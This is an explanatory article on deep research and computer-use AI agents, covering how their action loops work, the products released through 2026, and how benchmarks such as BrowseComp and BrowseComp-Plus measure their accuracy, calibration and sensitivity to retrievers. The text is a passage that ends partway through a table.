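# Deep research agents and computer-use agents: what they can do, where they fall short and how their accuracy is measured

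## How do deep research agents and computer-use agents differ from chatbots?

Deep research agents and computer-use agents are programs that use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for tasks that take many steps. A basic chatbot replies to a message with text. A deep research agent searches the web, reads many sources and then gives an answer or a cited report. A computer-use agent operates websites or desktop programs through the interface a person would use, clicking and typing, and sometimes runs code as well. Both are agents in the now usual sense of a language model that acts in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. The large AI companies first released such products between October 2024 and February 2025, and by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had built both capabilities into their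 main assistants.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) demonstrates a request to find a concert hall in London that seats 150 people, is free on a certain day, costs under £90 an hour, and has parking and wheelchair access. A chatbot working from memory can name halls that appeared in its training data, but its prices may be years old and it can't check whether a hall is free that day. With one web search, it can summarise the first few results, which may not mention parking. A deep research agent would run many searches, open each hall's page, drop the halls that fail a condition, look for more, and return a comparison with a link for each figure. It might still not find out which halls are free, because many booking sites show availability only after someone picks a day in a calendar. A computer-use agent would go to the hire site, enter the date, set the filters for capacity, price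 and access, and read the remaining results. If the user approved, it could also send the booking request.

When an agent acts on a website, its mistakes can have direct consequences, whereas a chatbot's error is a wrong sentence that the reader may catch before anything happens. The possible errors OpenAI lists for its computer-use model range from a typo in an email to buying the wrong item or permanently deleting an important document. OpenAI therefore trained the model to ask for confirmation before steps with outside effects, such as submitting an order.

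### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into a search or a click, carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model. The harness also gives the model tools, manages its memory and sets its limits.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early harness simple enough to show all the parts. At each step, the harness gave the model a summary containing the question, the text of the current web page and a little else. The model replied with one command: send a query to the Bing search engine, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage, or finish. The harness then ran the command and wrote a new summary. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model's only memory of earlier steps was what the summary recorded. The quote command saved a passage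 along with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model used the question and the saved passages to write its answer.

Later harnesses do far more to manage long tasks. A session in Google's *Gemini Deep Research* involves many model calls over several minutes and can take in hundreds of pages. Google's engineers wrote a task manager that keeps a shared record of progress, so one failed call doesn't restart the whole job and the user can switch off the computer while it runs. For memory, they combined a context window of one million tokens (the word fragments a model reads) with a system for looking up material from earlier in the session.

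For searching, the loop has a compact formal version. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, write the question as *q*, the observations as *o* and the actions as *a*. At step *t* the agent holds the history

*h*ₜ = (*q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

which is the question, everything the agent has observed so far and everything it has done so far. From this history it picks its next action, *a*ₜ, out of three:

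- Search. The agent submits a query to a search engine and receives the top *k* results, each consisting of a title, a web address and a snippet of text.
- Fetch. The agent submits a web address and receives the content of that page.
- Stop. The agent ends the search and outputs an answer, *ŷ*, together with the set of evidence it has collected.

Searching and fetching are separate actions because a search snippet shows only a line or two of a page, and the fact the agent needs may be much further down. The agent chooses each step based on the full history, so a name it finds on the fifth page can become its query at the sixth step. A fixed list of searches written at the start would not allow this. The agent also chooses when to stop, but the loop has no built-in signal that it has found enough, so it can stop too early or continue long after it should have finished. A chatbot that searches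 once and answers from the snippets is the simplest case of the same process.

### Deep search and deep research

Agents use these three actions for two jobs, deep search and deep research. Deep search takes many steps to find one short, checkable answer, such as a name or a date. Deep research produces a report that combines many sources. In the notation of Yu and colleagues, the research agent uses search and fetch to build a pool of documents, *D* = {*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ}, and then writes a report *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*), where *f* is the language model, which takes the question *q* and the pool *D* as input.

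In deep search, the hard part is finding a sparse fact, which then takes only a few words to write down. A research agent may find its material easily and still fail in writing the report. Yu and colleagues require that sources support the report's claims, that the report deal consistently with sources that disagree, and that it cover what the user asked. They require all three together because a report can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out half the question.

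Commercial research agents have extra features for this second job. Google's agent first divides the request into sub-tasks and shows the user the plan, which the user can edit. It then determines which sub-tasks can run at the same time and which must wait for others. Once the model determines that it has enough information, it drafts the report and checks its own draft for flaws, sometimes in several passes. At launch, the agent described in OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) took 5 to 30 minutes per request, could run Python code to analyse data and draw graphs, and cited specific sentences or passages from its sources.

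Products with "deep research" in their names also accept questions with one-word answers, so the name doesn't establish whether the task is to find a short answer or write a report. The distinction matters for measurement because an evaluator can compare a short answer with a known correct one, while a report has no single correct version.

### Seeing and acting on a screen

In the concert hall example, a cycle of computer use begins when the harness takes a screenshot of the hire site and adds it to the model's context, next to the instruction and the earlier screenshots and actions. The model writes some reasoning, such as that the date box is still empty, and then outputs an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The harness moves a virtual mouse to that point and clicks, which opens a calendar. The next cycle starts with a new screenshot. OpenAI calls the three stages perception,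 reasoning and action, and its model repeats them until it judges the task finished or needs the user.

The MAI-UI Team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, gives a formal version in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), and it has the same shape as the search loop, with the user's instruction in place of the question. The observation at each step has up to three parts:

*o*ₜ = (*o*ₜ^GUI, *o*ₜ^CLI, *o*ₜ^API)

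The GUI (graphical user interface) part is the screenshot. The CLI (command-line interface) part holds the output of commands the agent types as text. An API (application programming interface) lets one program query another directly, and the API part holds replies from services such as a search engine. Any part may be empty. The agent's possible actions include clicking, double-clicking, dragging, typing, opening an app, waiting, running a command, calling an outside service and asking the user a question. The last action ends the task and includes a status of success or failed. That status is only the agent's own judgment, so confirming that the task was done requires a separate check.

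Screenshots work for any program with a display, but using them is slow, since every box on a form takes at least a click and some typing, and the model has to judge coordinates from a picture. On the web, an agent can read the page's structure instead. A browser builds each page from a text description in a language called HTML and holds it as a tree of elements (buttons, links, text boxes) known as the document object model, or DOM. An agent that reads this tree can name the element it wants instead of estimating its coordinates. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) defined every action as an element on the page paired with an operation (clicking it, typing into it or selecting an option from it). Pages in its collection had 1,135 elements on average, which made it too expensive to give a large model the whole page. A small language model therefore ranked the elements first, and a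 larger one chose among the leading candidates as if answering a multiple-choice question.

Code goes further by letting an agent do many things in one action. The software company Yutori added this ability to its web agent, and *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) shows the same tasks with and without it. Collecting the data from one crowded page took 22 steps with screenshots and clicks alone, and 5 steps with access to the DOM and to JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Completing a form of several pages took two minutes without this access and one minute with it. These are single demonstrations that the seller chose, so they show how code can help but give little evidence of how much time or how many steps it usually saves.

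Another of Yutori's examples suggests what code can miss. The agent had to find which sizes of a Nike shoe were in stock, so it wrote a short script that read all 17 sizes at once and counted a size as sold out if its label was grey or struck through. A person would see this at a glance, but the agent had to work out the site's convention before its code could use it. If the agent had got the convention wrong, the script would have returned a table that looked fine but was false. Yutori's solution is to use code for the tedious part and look at the rendered page to verify the result.

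The command line plays a similar part on a desktop. It suits structured work such as processing data or moving files, where one line of text can replace a long series of clicks. The Alibaba team found that commands and clicks were the two most common kinds of action its agent took in computer-use tasks. The agent can also issue several actions in one turn without checking the screen in between, and it did so in more than 40% of its outputs on those tasks. This saves time when each result is predictable, but the later actions could go wrong if the first click opened an unexpected window.

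### From WebGPT to the products of 2026

WebGPT (December 2021) trained GPT-3, which had never seen the format of a browser command, to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 records of people doing the same task with the same browser. Around 16,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers were then used to steer it towards the kind people preferred. Mind2Web, a research dataset from June 2023, dealt with operating web pages rather than just reading them. Crowd workers proposed and demonstrated 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. Models predicted the next action on saved copies of the pages, so their choices did not affect the live sites.

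On 22 October 2024, Anthropic gave developers a public test version of a model that could look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). In one of Anthropic's examples, the model is told to fill out a form with data from the user's computer and the web, and would break the task into checking a spreadsheet, opening a browser, finding the right pages and completing the fields. Anthropic called the feature experimental and warned that the model still had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. Less than two months later, on 11 December, Google added Deep Research to the paid tier of Gemini (Android Authority, 2024).

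OpenAI released one agent of each kind within two weeks. *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced the computer-use agent on 23 January. Operator was available to paying users in the United States and used its own browser for jobs such as filling out forms and ordering groceries. It handed control back to the user for logins, payment details and the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The deep research product followed on 2 February. Its training differed from WebGPT's. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, and the model learned to plan a search and to backtrack when a line of inquiry failed.

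Operator could click and type but could not analyse material in depth or write a detailed report. Deep research could do both but could not use a site's controls to narrow the results, or reach pages behind a login. OpenAI also noticed that many of the requests users sent to Operator suited deep research better. Its solution, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* on 17 July 2025, was a single agent with a visual browser, a text-only browser for quick reading, a command line and direct connections to other services, all on one virtual computer. The agent could download a file in the browser, process it with a command and then open the result on screen.

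In 2026 it became normal for one product to combine these abilities. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July with the announcement *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). It can research a market, compare sources, edit the user's documents, and click and type in desktop programs in the background, and it can work for hours if the project needs it. Anthropic gave Claude its own browser inside Cowork, its agent for office tasks, so that Claude can open sites, read pages and work in them. Anthropic then merged Cowork with the Claude chatbot, in September for individual subscribers and, according to its *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), by 23 October for large organisations.

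OpenAI later introduced dots, always-on agents that start work unprompted, in *Introducing dots* (29 September 2026), and extended them to a cheaper subscription on 2 December (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The errand begins as research and ends as computer use. A person who opens a "chatbot" at the end of 2026 may well be using an agent, so it is now more useful to distinguish between ways of handling a request than between products.

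### The vocabulary of measurement

Deep research and computer use have separate benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, BrowseComp tests whether agents can locate hard-to-find facts, while WebVoyager tests them on live websites and OSWorld tests them on tasks across a whole desktop.

Overall accuracy is the share of all tasks in a benchmark that the scoring rule counts as correct. It is usually called the success rate when an agent carries out tasks rather than answers questions. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) assembled a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites, so an agent that completed 150 of them would have a success rate of 50%. The figure gives easy and hard tasks the same weight, and two agents with equal scores can fail at very different tasks.

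An evaluator usually needs the trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and observations, to score a task that leaves no written answer. For a restaurant search, it would include each click, each typed word and the screenshot that followed. People can read these records to decide whether the agent succeeded, but this takes a long time, so many benchmarks use a language model instead, called an LLM judge. The judge that Xue and colleagues built first lists the requirements in the task description, such as the restaurant's location and rating. It then selects the relevant screenshots and labels the attempt a success or failure.

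A step budget limits how many rounds of action an agent may take on a task. In the tests of WebGPT, the budget was 100 browsing actions. A command in the wrong format did nothing but still counted toward the limit. When the budget ran out, the model had to write its answer from the passages it had already quoted.

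## How is accuracy measured on facts that are hard to find on the web?

Deep search is easy to score when the answers are short, but writing questions hard enough to test it takes more work. By early 2025, older sets of factual questions had become too easy for agents with a search tool. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* gives the example of SimpleQA, a set of short questions on which GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, scored close to the maximum once it could browse. In April 2025 OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that can require visiting tens or even hundreds of websites.

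OpenAI compares BrowseComp to programming competitions, whose puzzles test a real skill but don't look much like a programmer's ordinary work. Few people would ask a research agent a BrowseComp question, but to answer one, an agent has to keep going after many failed searches and find new ways to search, which is also useful for ordinary requests.

### Writing a question backwards

OpenAI had people, whom it calls trainers, write the questions. Each trainer started with a fact, often from a subject they knew well, and built a question around it. They usually combined several characteristics, each shared by many things, so that only one thing had all of them. The answer had to be short, indisputable and fixed over time, which ruled out prices and current office-holders.

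The trainers then checked that the question was hard. They confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and an early version of deep research all failed to solve it. They ran five different Google searches to make sure the answer was not on the first page of results. They also aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes. According to *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* by Weights & Biases, the trainers revised or rejected any question that someone could answer quickly.

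Here is an invented question of this type. Suppose a trainer knows a novel called *The Harbour Ledger*, by Ines Halloran, published in 1956 (neither exists). The trainer reads up on Halloran's life and the history of the book, and writes: which novel, published between 1950 and 1965, has an author who had worked as a ship's radio operator, won a regional prize that ran for fewer than ten years, and later became a radio play? That might take half an hour. The agent has to work in the opposite direction:

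1. The agent searches for the question almost word for word. It gets lists of famous sea novels, because no single page mentions all the conditions.
2. It looks for the condition with the shortest list of possible matches. Thousands of novels became radio plays, and nobody keeps a directory of novelists who once worked as radio operators. But a prize that ran for a few years has only a few winners. The agent searches for regional prizes that began and ended around this time and finds 35 of them, with about 250 winning books.
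3. It opens the lists of winners and looks up the authors. Most drop out after one search snippet, because they were teachers or journalists.
4. One winner looks right. The dates fit, the book became a radio play, and the author had been a radio operator. The author's obituary, however, says that the job was at a station on shore. An agent that doesn't open the obituary will stop here with a wrong answer.
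5. The agent goes back to the list and reaches *The Harbour Ledger*. A profile in a local newspaper says that Halloran spent eight years on cargo ships. A search for the title and the word "radio" finds nothing, because the broadcaster renamed the play. The agent searches the broadcaster's archive for Halloran's name instead, and there it is.
6. Every condition now holds, so the agent stops and gives the title.

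Someone who already has the title can check it in a few minutes with four lookups. The grader only compares the agent's title with the trainer's. There is no partial credit, so an agent that finds the right prize but chooses the wrong winner scores zero.

In OpenAI's tests, too, answers were harder to find than to check. Weights & Biases reports that deep research failed some questions in all 64 attempts. When OpenAI supplied the answer, the agent could find supporting evidence for most of these questions. In those cases, it could access the relevant pages, but its earlier searches hadn't led to them.

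Writing backwards has a weakness, though. The trainer knows that *The Harbour Ledger* meets every condition but can't easily know that no other novel does. Suppose that 100,000 novels came out in those years, that a former ship's radio operator wrote one in 500, that one in 400 won a short-lived regional prize, and that one in 10 became a radio play. If these characteristics are independent, the expected number of other novels that fit by chance is

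100,000 × 1/500 × 1/400 × 1/10 = 0.05

or about one chance in 20 that the question has a second correct answer. Without the radio play, the expected number rises to 0.5. Trainers therefore added layers of conditions, but some faulty questions still got through. BrowseComp originally had 1,287 questions, and OpenAI removed about 21 of them because they were ambiguous or had an incorrect reference answer.

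### How well did people do?

OpenAI also had human trainers attempt 1,255 of the questions. Weights & Biases reports that they solved 29.2% within two hours, and that 86.4% of those answers matched the reference. "Solved" must therefore mean that the person had found an answer they were willing to give, since about one in seven of these answers did not match. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all attempted questions on which a person produced the reference answer:

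0.292 × 0.864 ≈ 0.252

That is about a quarter, or roughly 317 questions. On almost 890 others, nobody had an answer when the time was up.

About 50 answers did not match the reference answers. The person may have settled for a near miss, like the radio operator who worked on shore. It is also possible that the question has a second correct answer that its writer didn't know about, or that the reference answer is wrong. People were right on about 25% of the questions they tried if every mismatch was their own mistake, and on 29% if every mismatch was due to a flaw in the benchmark. In the second case, at least 4% of the questions are defective.

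A larger concern is that the whole benchmark might have the same rate of faults. If 13.6% of all reference answers were faulty, an agent that answered every question correctly would score only about 86%. The best agents now score above 90%, so either faults are rarer than that or some agents have seen the reference answers, which can leak onto the web or into training data.

The human result is a poor measure of what people can do at their best. Trainers wrote questions about their own interests, so a person trying someone else's question was probably often outside their own field. A specialist in postwar fiction might recognise the Halloran novel at once. The trial does show that a capable person with a search engine and two hours usually fails to find the answer, as OpenAI intended.

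### From 2% to over 90%

In the first BrowseComp results, GPT-4o with browsing answered 1.9% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's deep research answered 51.5%. Both could search the web, so access alone was not enough to score well. o1 had no browser and still answered almost 10% correctly, about five times GPT-4o's score with one. A model that has read about Halloran in training can put the clues together and propose the title from memory. A BrowseComp score therefore reflects memory and reasoning as well as search skill. Deep research had the advantage in all three, and OpenAI had trained it for this kind of persistent browsing.

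OpenAI's screening of the questions explains part of the gap. Trainers kept only questions that GPT-4o had failed, so its score was bound to be close to zero. An early version of deep research had also failed them, but the later version solved half. The product had probably improved, but a model can also fail a question once and solve it on the next try.

| Reported | Agent | Share of questions correct |
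|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% |
| April 2025 | o1, without browsing | almost 10% |
| April 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 51.5% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, single agent | 88.0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

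The June figures come from a comparison in R&D World (2026), which took them from the companies' own documents, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Several Mythos 5 agents working together reached 93.3%. The September figures come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

In 17 months the number of questions that the best single agent missed fell from about 614 to about 108. Most of that happened by June 2026, and the leading models have since been close together. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is 1.1 percentage points, or about 14 questions. To judge whether a lead of this size means much, treat the 1,266 questions as a random sample of all the questions that trainers could have written. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is then

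√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.915 × 0.085 / 1,266) ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.5 points either way. A comparison of the two models question by question could be more precise, but the published totals don't allow one. On these figures I would not rank the top three.

Scores also depend on how companies run the test. OpenAI reports each model's best score across effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. A user on a lower setting may get less accurate answers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 give a rough idea of how much a score can vary for reasons other than the model. They have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but one table lists Mythos 5 at 88.0% and the other lists Fable 5 at 87.4%, a difference of about eight questions. That difference could come from chance, a different harness, or Fable 5's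 safety filter, which sometimes hands a task to an older model partway through.

Search engine results also change between one test and the next. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) avoids this by giving every agent the same fixed collection of pages. Cost is another problem, especially for universities, so *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) uses a sample of 120 BrowseComp questions, with 60 for developing an agent and 60 for testing it. With 60 test questions, each answer is worth 1.7 percentage points, and an agent that gets half of them right has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Such a result can show that one agent is much better than another, but it can't be placed in the table above with any confidence.

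The three largest American developers have all released newer models since September. Google announced its model on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), Anthropic on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and OpenAI in mid-November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The best score in the table is therefore better read as the level in September 2026 than as the current limit.

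### Does an agent know when it is wrong?

An agent that is right 90% of the time is much more useful if it can identify the doubtful 10%. Evaluators test this by asking the agent to state its confidence in each answer, such as 80%. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

To calculate the calibration error, an evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The usual formula is

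calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accᵦ − confᵦ|

where *N* is the number of answers, *n*ᵦ is the number in group *b*, accᵦ is the share of that group that is correct, and confᵦ is the group's average confidence. Some evaluators square the gaps before averaging and take the square root at the end, which makes large gaps count for more.

Suppose an agent answers 20 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
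|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 35 points |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 20 points |
| 30% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 5 points |

The calibration error is (10/20 × 35) + (6/20 × 20) + (4/20 × 5) = 24.5 points. The agent got half the questions right, but its average confidence was 74.5%, so it was heavily overconfident.

OpenAI found this kind of overconfidence in its own models. According to Weights & Biases' account of the results, models with browsing often stated high confidence in wrong answers, and deep research in particular could overestimate how reliable its retrieved material was. One plausible reason is that a search nearly always returns something, so unlike a model without a browser, an agent usually has pages to support its guess. In the Halloran question, for example, the radio operator on shore fits almost every condition, and an agent that finds him can cite real pages for a wrong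 answer.

The confidence figures were still useful. When OpenAI let deep research try a question many times, the best way to choose among the answers was best-of-*N*, which keeps the attempt with the highest confidence. That can work only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The invented agent above also tends to give right answers higher confidence. Its answers with 95% confidence are correct only 60% of the time, but they are still correct more often than its answers with 70% or 30% confidence. A user who knew its record could treat "95%" as "60%" and make sensible decisions.

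An agent that assigns 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Because a low calibration error can hide this problem, an evaluator should also check whether the agent is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

Rising accuracy can also make an agent seem better calibrated when it is no better at recognising its own mistakes. An agent that states 95% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 43.5 points at deep research's accuracy of 51.5%, but only 3.5 points at GPT-6 Astra's 91.5%. OpenAI's September table gives only accuracy for BrowseComp. A user can expect about one wrong answer in 12 from GPT-6 Astra on questions like these, but the table doesn't show whether the agent expresses doubt about the answers it gets wrong.

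### Complete lists

Questions with a single short answer are easy to grade, but they leave out much of what people use research agents for. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) is a benchmark for requests that need a complete list, such as every clinical trial of an mRNA vaccine that began in 2024. No one page has the whole list, so the agent may have to visit hundreds of sources and combine what it finds.

Duplicates are one difficulty. A company may appear under its full legal name on one site, an abbreviation on another and a subsidiary's name on a third. An agent that doesn't recognise these as the same company lists it more than once, which *DeepSearchQA* describes as a common failure in its experiments.

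Two standard measures of a list's accuracy are precision, the share of the agent's entries that belong on the list, and recall, the share of the true list that the agent found. Suppose 20 companies meet a user's conditions, and an agent returns 24 entries: 16 correct companies, 4 repeats of those companies under other names, and 4 companies that don't qualify. If the repeats count as errors, precision is 16/24, or 67%, and recall is 16/20, or 80%. Removing the repeats would raise precision to 80% and leave recall unchanged. The agent would have to search more to find the four missing companies, and each further search might add more wrong ones. Under a rule that accepts only a complete and correct list, the agent scores zero with or without the repeats.

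Knowing when to stop is perhaps the hardest part, and *DeepSearchQA* treats it as the most critical ability it tests. In the Halloran question, the agent can stop once one novel meets every condition. When a question asks for a list, the agent has no such signal, because if the last ten searches found nothing new, the list may be complete or the searches may have been bad.

An agent could estimate how many results it has missed by using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose that one search strategy finds 15 companies, a second finds 12, and 9 appear in both. If the two strategies are independent, the estimated total is 15 × 12 / 9 = 20. The agent has found 18 different companies, so about two are missing. But two strategies that use the same search engine tend to miss the same obscure companies. The estimate is then too low, and the agent would stop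 searching too early because it would seem to have found nearly everything.

Google announced state-of-the-art results on this benchmark in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, for an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro. In *DeepSearchQA*, the accuracy of Gemini Deep Research rose steadily as it made more attempts. Extra attempts can help with lists, since a second pass can find items that the first one missed. A score on this benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts went into it.

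### Other languages and images

BrowseComp's questions are in English, and a high score on them doesn't guarantee similar performance in other languages. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) built a counterpart for the Chinese web, *BrowseComp-ZH*, within weeks of the original. Translating the English questions wouldn't have tested how well agents search the Chinese web, because they could still find the answers on English pages. The Chinese web has its own encyclopedias, forums and search engines, and much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, which outside search engines cover poorly. An agent may read Chinese well and still fail because its search tool never returns the right page.

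BrowseComp is also limited to text, while many facts on the web exist only in a photograph, a map or a scanned page. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026) has 300 questions that combine images with text. A team of more than 20 researchers wrote them, and they vary in the number of hops, or linked steps in which each finding leads to the next, and in how the agent has to use the images. At the simplest level, the agent connects one part of an image with a piece of text, such as the name on a lifebelt with an entry in a shipping register. At the next level, it combines several parts of one image, such as the lifebelt and the flag at the stern. At the most complex level, it reasons across different images, for instance to decide whether two photographs taken decades apart show the same harbour.

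The final answers are still short and checkable, but *BrowseComp-V³* adds sub-goals, which are intermediate findings that experts have confirmed an agent needs. Suppose a question requires the agent to read a ship's name in an image, identify its owner and then find a crew list. BrowseComp would give a zero both to an agent that misreads the name and to one that finds the crew list but chooses the wrong sailor. With sub-goals, an evaluator can tell that the first agent has a problem with reading images and the second with checking its answer.

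The extra detail requires experts to check every intermediate step, and the benchmark has only 300 questions, less than a quarter of BrowseComp's total. If an agent gets half of them right, its score has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points either way, compared with under 3 on the full BrowseComp. The more recent *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) is a stress test that combines the two extensions, with questions in several languages and with images.

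## How much do tools, computing budget and repeated attempts change a score?

The companies that reported the BrowseComp scores in the previous section each chose their own search tool, harness and token limit. These choices, as well as the model, can greatly affect a score. When researchers changed only the search tool, GPT-5's accuracy on a version of BrowseComp rose from 55.9% to 70.1%.

### A fixed collection of pages

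That experiment used *BrowseComp-Plus*, in which every agent searches the same 100,195 saved pages. On the live web, an evaluator who tests two agents a month apart can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better search, partly because commercial search engines don't disclose how they rank pages.

BrowseComp consists only of questions and answers, so the researchers first had to find pages that support each answer. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for a web page to back up every clue. For 124 of the 1,266 questions, o3 returned nothing usable. The researchers dropped another 137 because at least one page failed to download, and some of the addresses were invented.

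Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. A student had to mark the passage supporting each clue and confirm that the passages together answered the whole question. If something was missing, the student searched the web for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.

A collection of only supporting pages would be too easy to search, so the researchers added misleading ones. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the researchers ran these through Google and saved up to 100 results for each. For the invented Halloran question, one query might be "novelists who worked at sea", which would return pages about dozens of wrong novelists. Each question has, on average, about 6 supporting pages and 76 misleading ones.

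### Changing only the retriever

A retriever is the part of a search tool that ranks pages for a query. The researchers compared several, including BM25, which matches keywords, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches by meaning.

BM25 dates from the 1990s. It ranks each page by adding up a score for every query word *w* that appears on it:

score = Σ idf(*w*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*))

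Here *f* is the number of times the word appears on the page, *L* is the page's length divided by the average length, and *k* and *b* are constants. The term idf(*w*) is larger for words that appear on fewer pages, so a rare word such as "Halloran" adds more to the score than "novel". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a longer page gets a lower score for the same number of matches.

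Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and the search tool returns the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Suppose the local newspaper describes Halloran as a "wireless officer on freighters". A BM25 search for "ship's radio operator" would find no matching words in that phrase, but an embedding search could still rank the page highly.

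In the main experiment, each search returned five pages, each cut to its first 512 tokens to save money. An LLM judge compared the final answers with the reference answers.

| Agent | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question (BM25 / Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 / 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 / 6.0 |
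| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 / 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 / 8.7 |
| Search-R1 (32B) | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 / 1.7 |

Every agent in the table scored higher with Qwen3-Embedding-8B than with BM25, and made slightly fewer searches. GPT-5 answered about 118 more questions correctly. The retriever also changed the order of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 3.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4 with BM25 but 7.5 points behind it with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

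The model still matters a great deal. With the same BM25 retriever, GPT-5 scored 55.9% and Search-R1, an open model trained to search, scored 3.86%. Search-R1 made fewer than two searches per question, and hardly any BrowseComp question can be solved with so few.

A single search with either retriever found few of the supporting pages. With the complete question as the query, the top five results contained 1.2% of them using BM25 and 14.5% using Qwen3-Embedding-8B. GPT-5 kept rewriting its queries and, over a whole run, found 62% with BM25 and 79% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

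The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting pages so that it didn't have to search for them. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to find the pages with BM25. This suggests that GPT-4.1 had more trouble finding the pages than reasoning about them.

Other settings had effects of a similar size. Giving GPT-4.1 a tool to open whole pages, instead of showing it only the first 512 tokens, raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. Reasoning effort also mattered for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. The 20-billion-parameter version made about 2 searches per question and scored 13.4% at low effort, compared with about 24 searches and 34.6% at high effort. The 120-billion-parameter version scored 24.9% at low effort.

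### What a fixed collection leaves out

An agent working with saved pages doesn't have to cope with pages that won't load, sites that block it or articles that have changed since the search engine last indexed them, as it would on the live web. The selection of questions also favours the agent, because the researchers kept a question only if o3 or a student could find its evidence and that evidence could be downloaded. This would tend to exclude questions that depend on a badly scanned register or a site that blocks automated visitors.

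The collection may also lack pages that a good searcher would want. In the Halloran question, the agent worked through 35 short-lived prizes, most of which did not help. The saved pages would cover the prize Halloran won but might not cover the other 34. An agent could therefore score lower here for searching in an unusual way that could help it on the real web.

Size is another difference. To test its effect, the researchers added general web pages until the collection held almost 9.8 million. The retrievers kept their ranking, but with BM25 the two open models in this test swapped places, although the researchers concluded that the ranking of agents had also stayed the same. Search-R1 led Qwen3-32B by 3.9% to 3.5% on the original pages and trailed it by 4.7% to 5.4% on the larger collection, but differences this small could be chance. The advantage of Qwen3-Embedding-8B over BM25 also shrank,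 from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and from 6.5 to 3.6 for Search-R1. Both models are weak searchers, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's 14-point gain would remain in a larger collection.

Some agents now work without a retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the agent searches the BrowseComp-Plus pages with command-line tools instead of an index. That experiment used a random sample of 50 questions, so a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points.

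### One agent or a team

A company can also use more computing power on each question by running several agents. Anthropic (2026) did this with Claude Mythos 5 on the full BrowseComp, and R&D World lists a similar pair of scores for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

| Model | Set-up | Token limit | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
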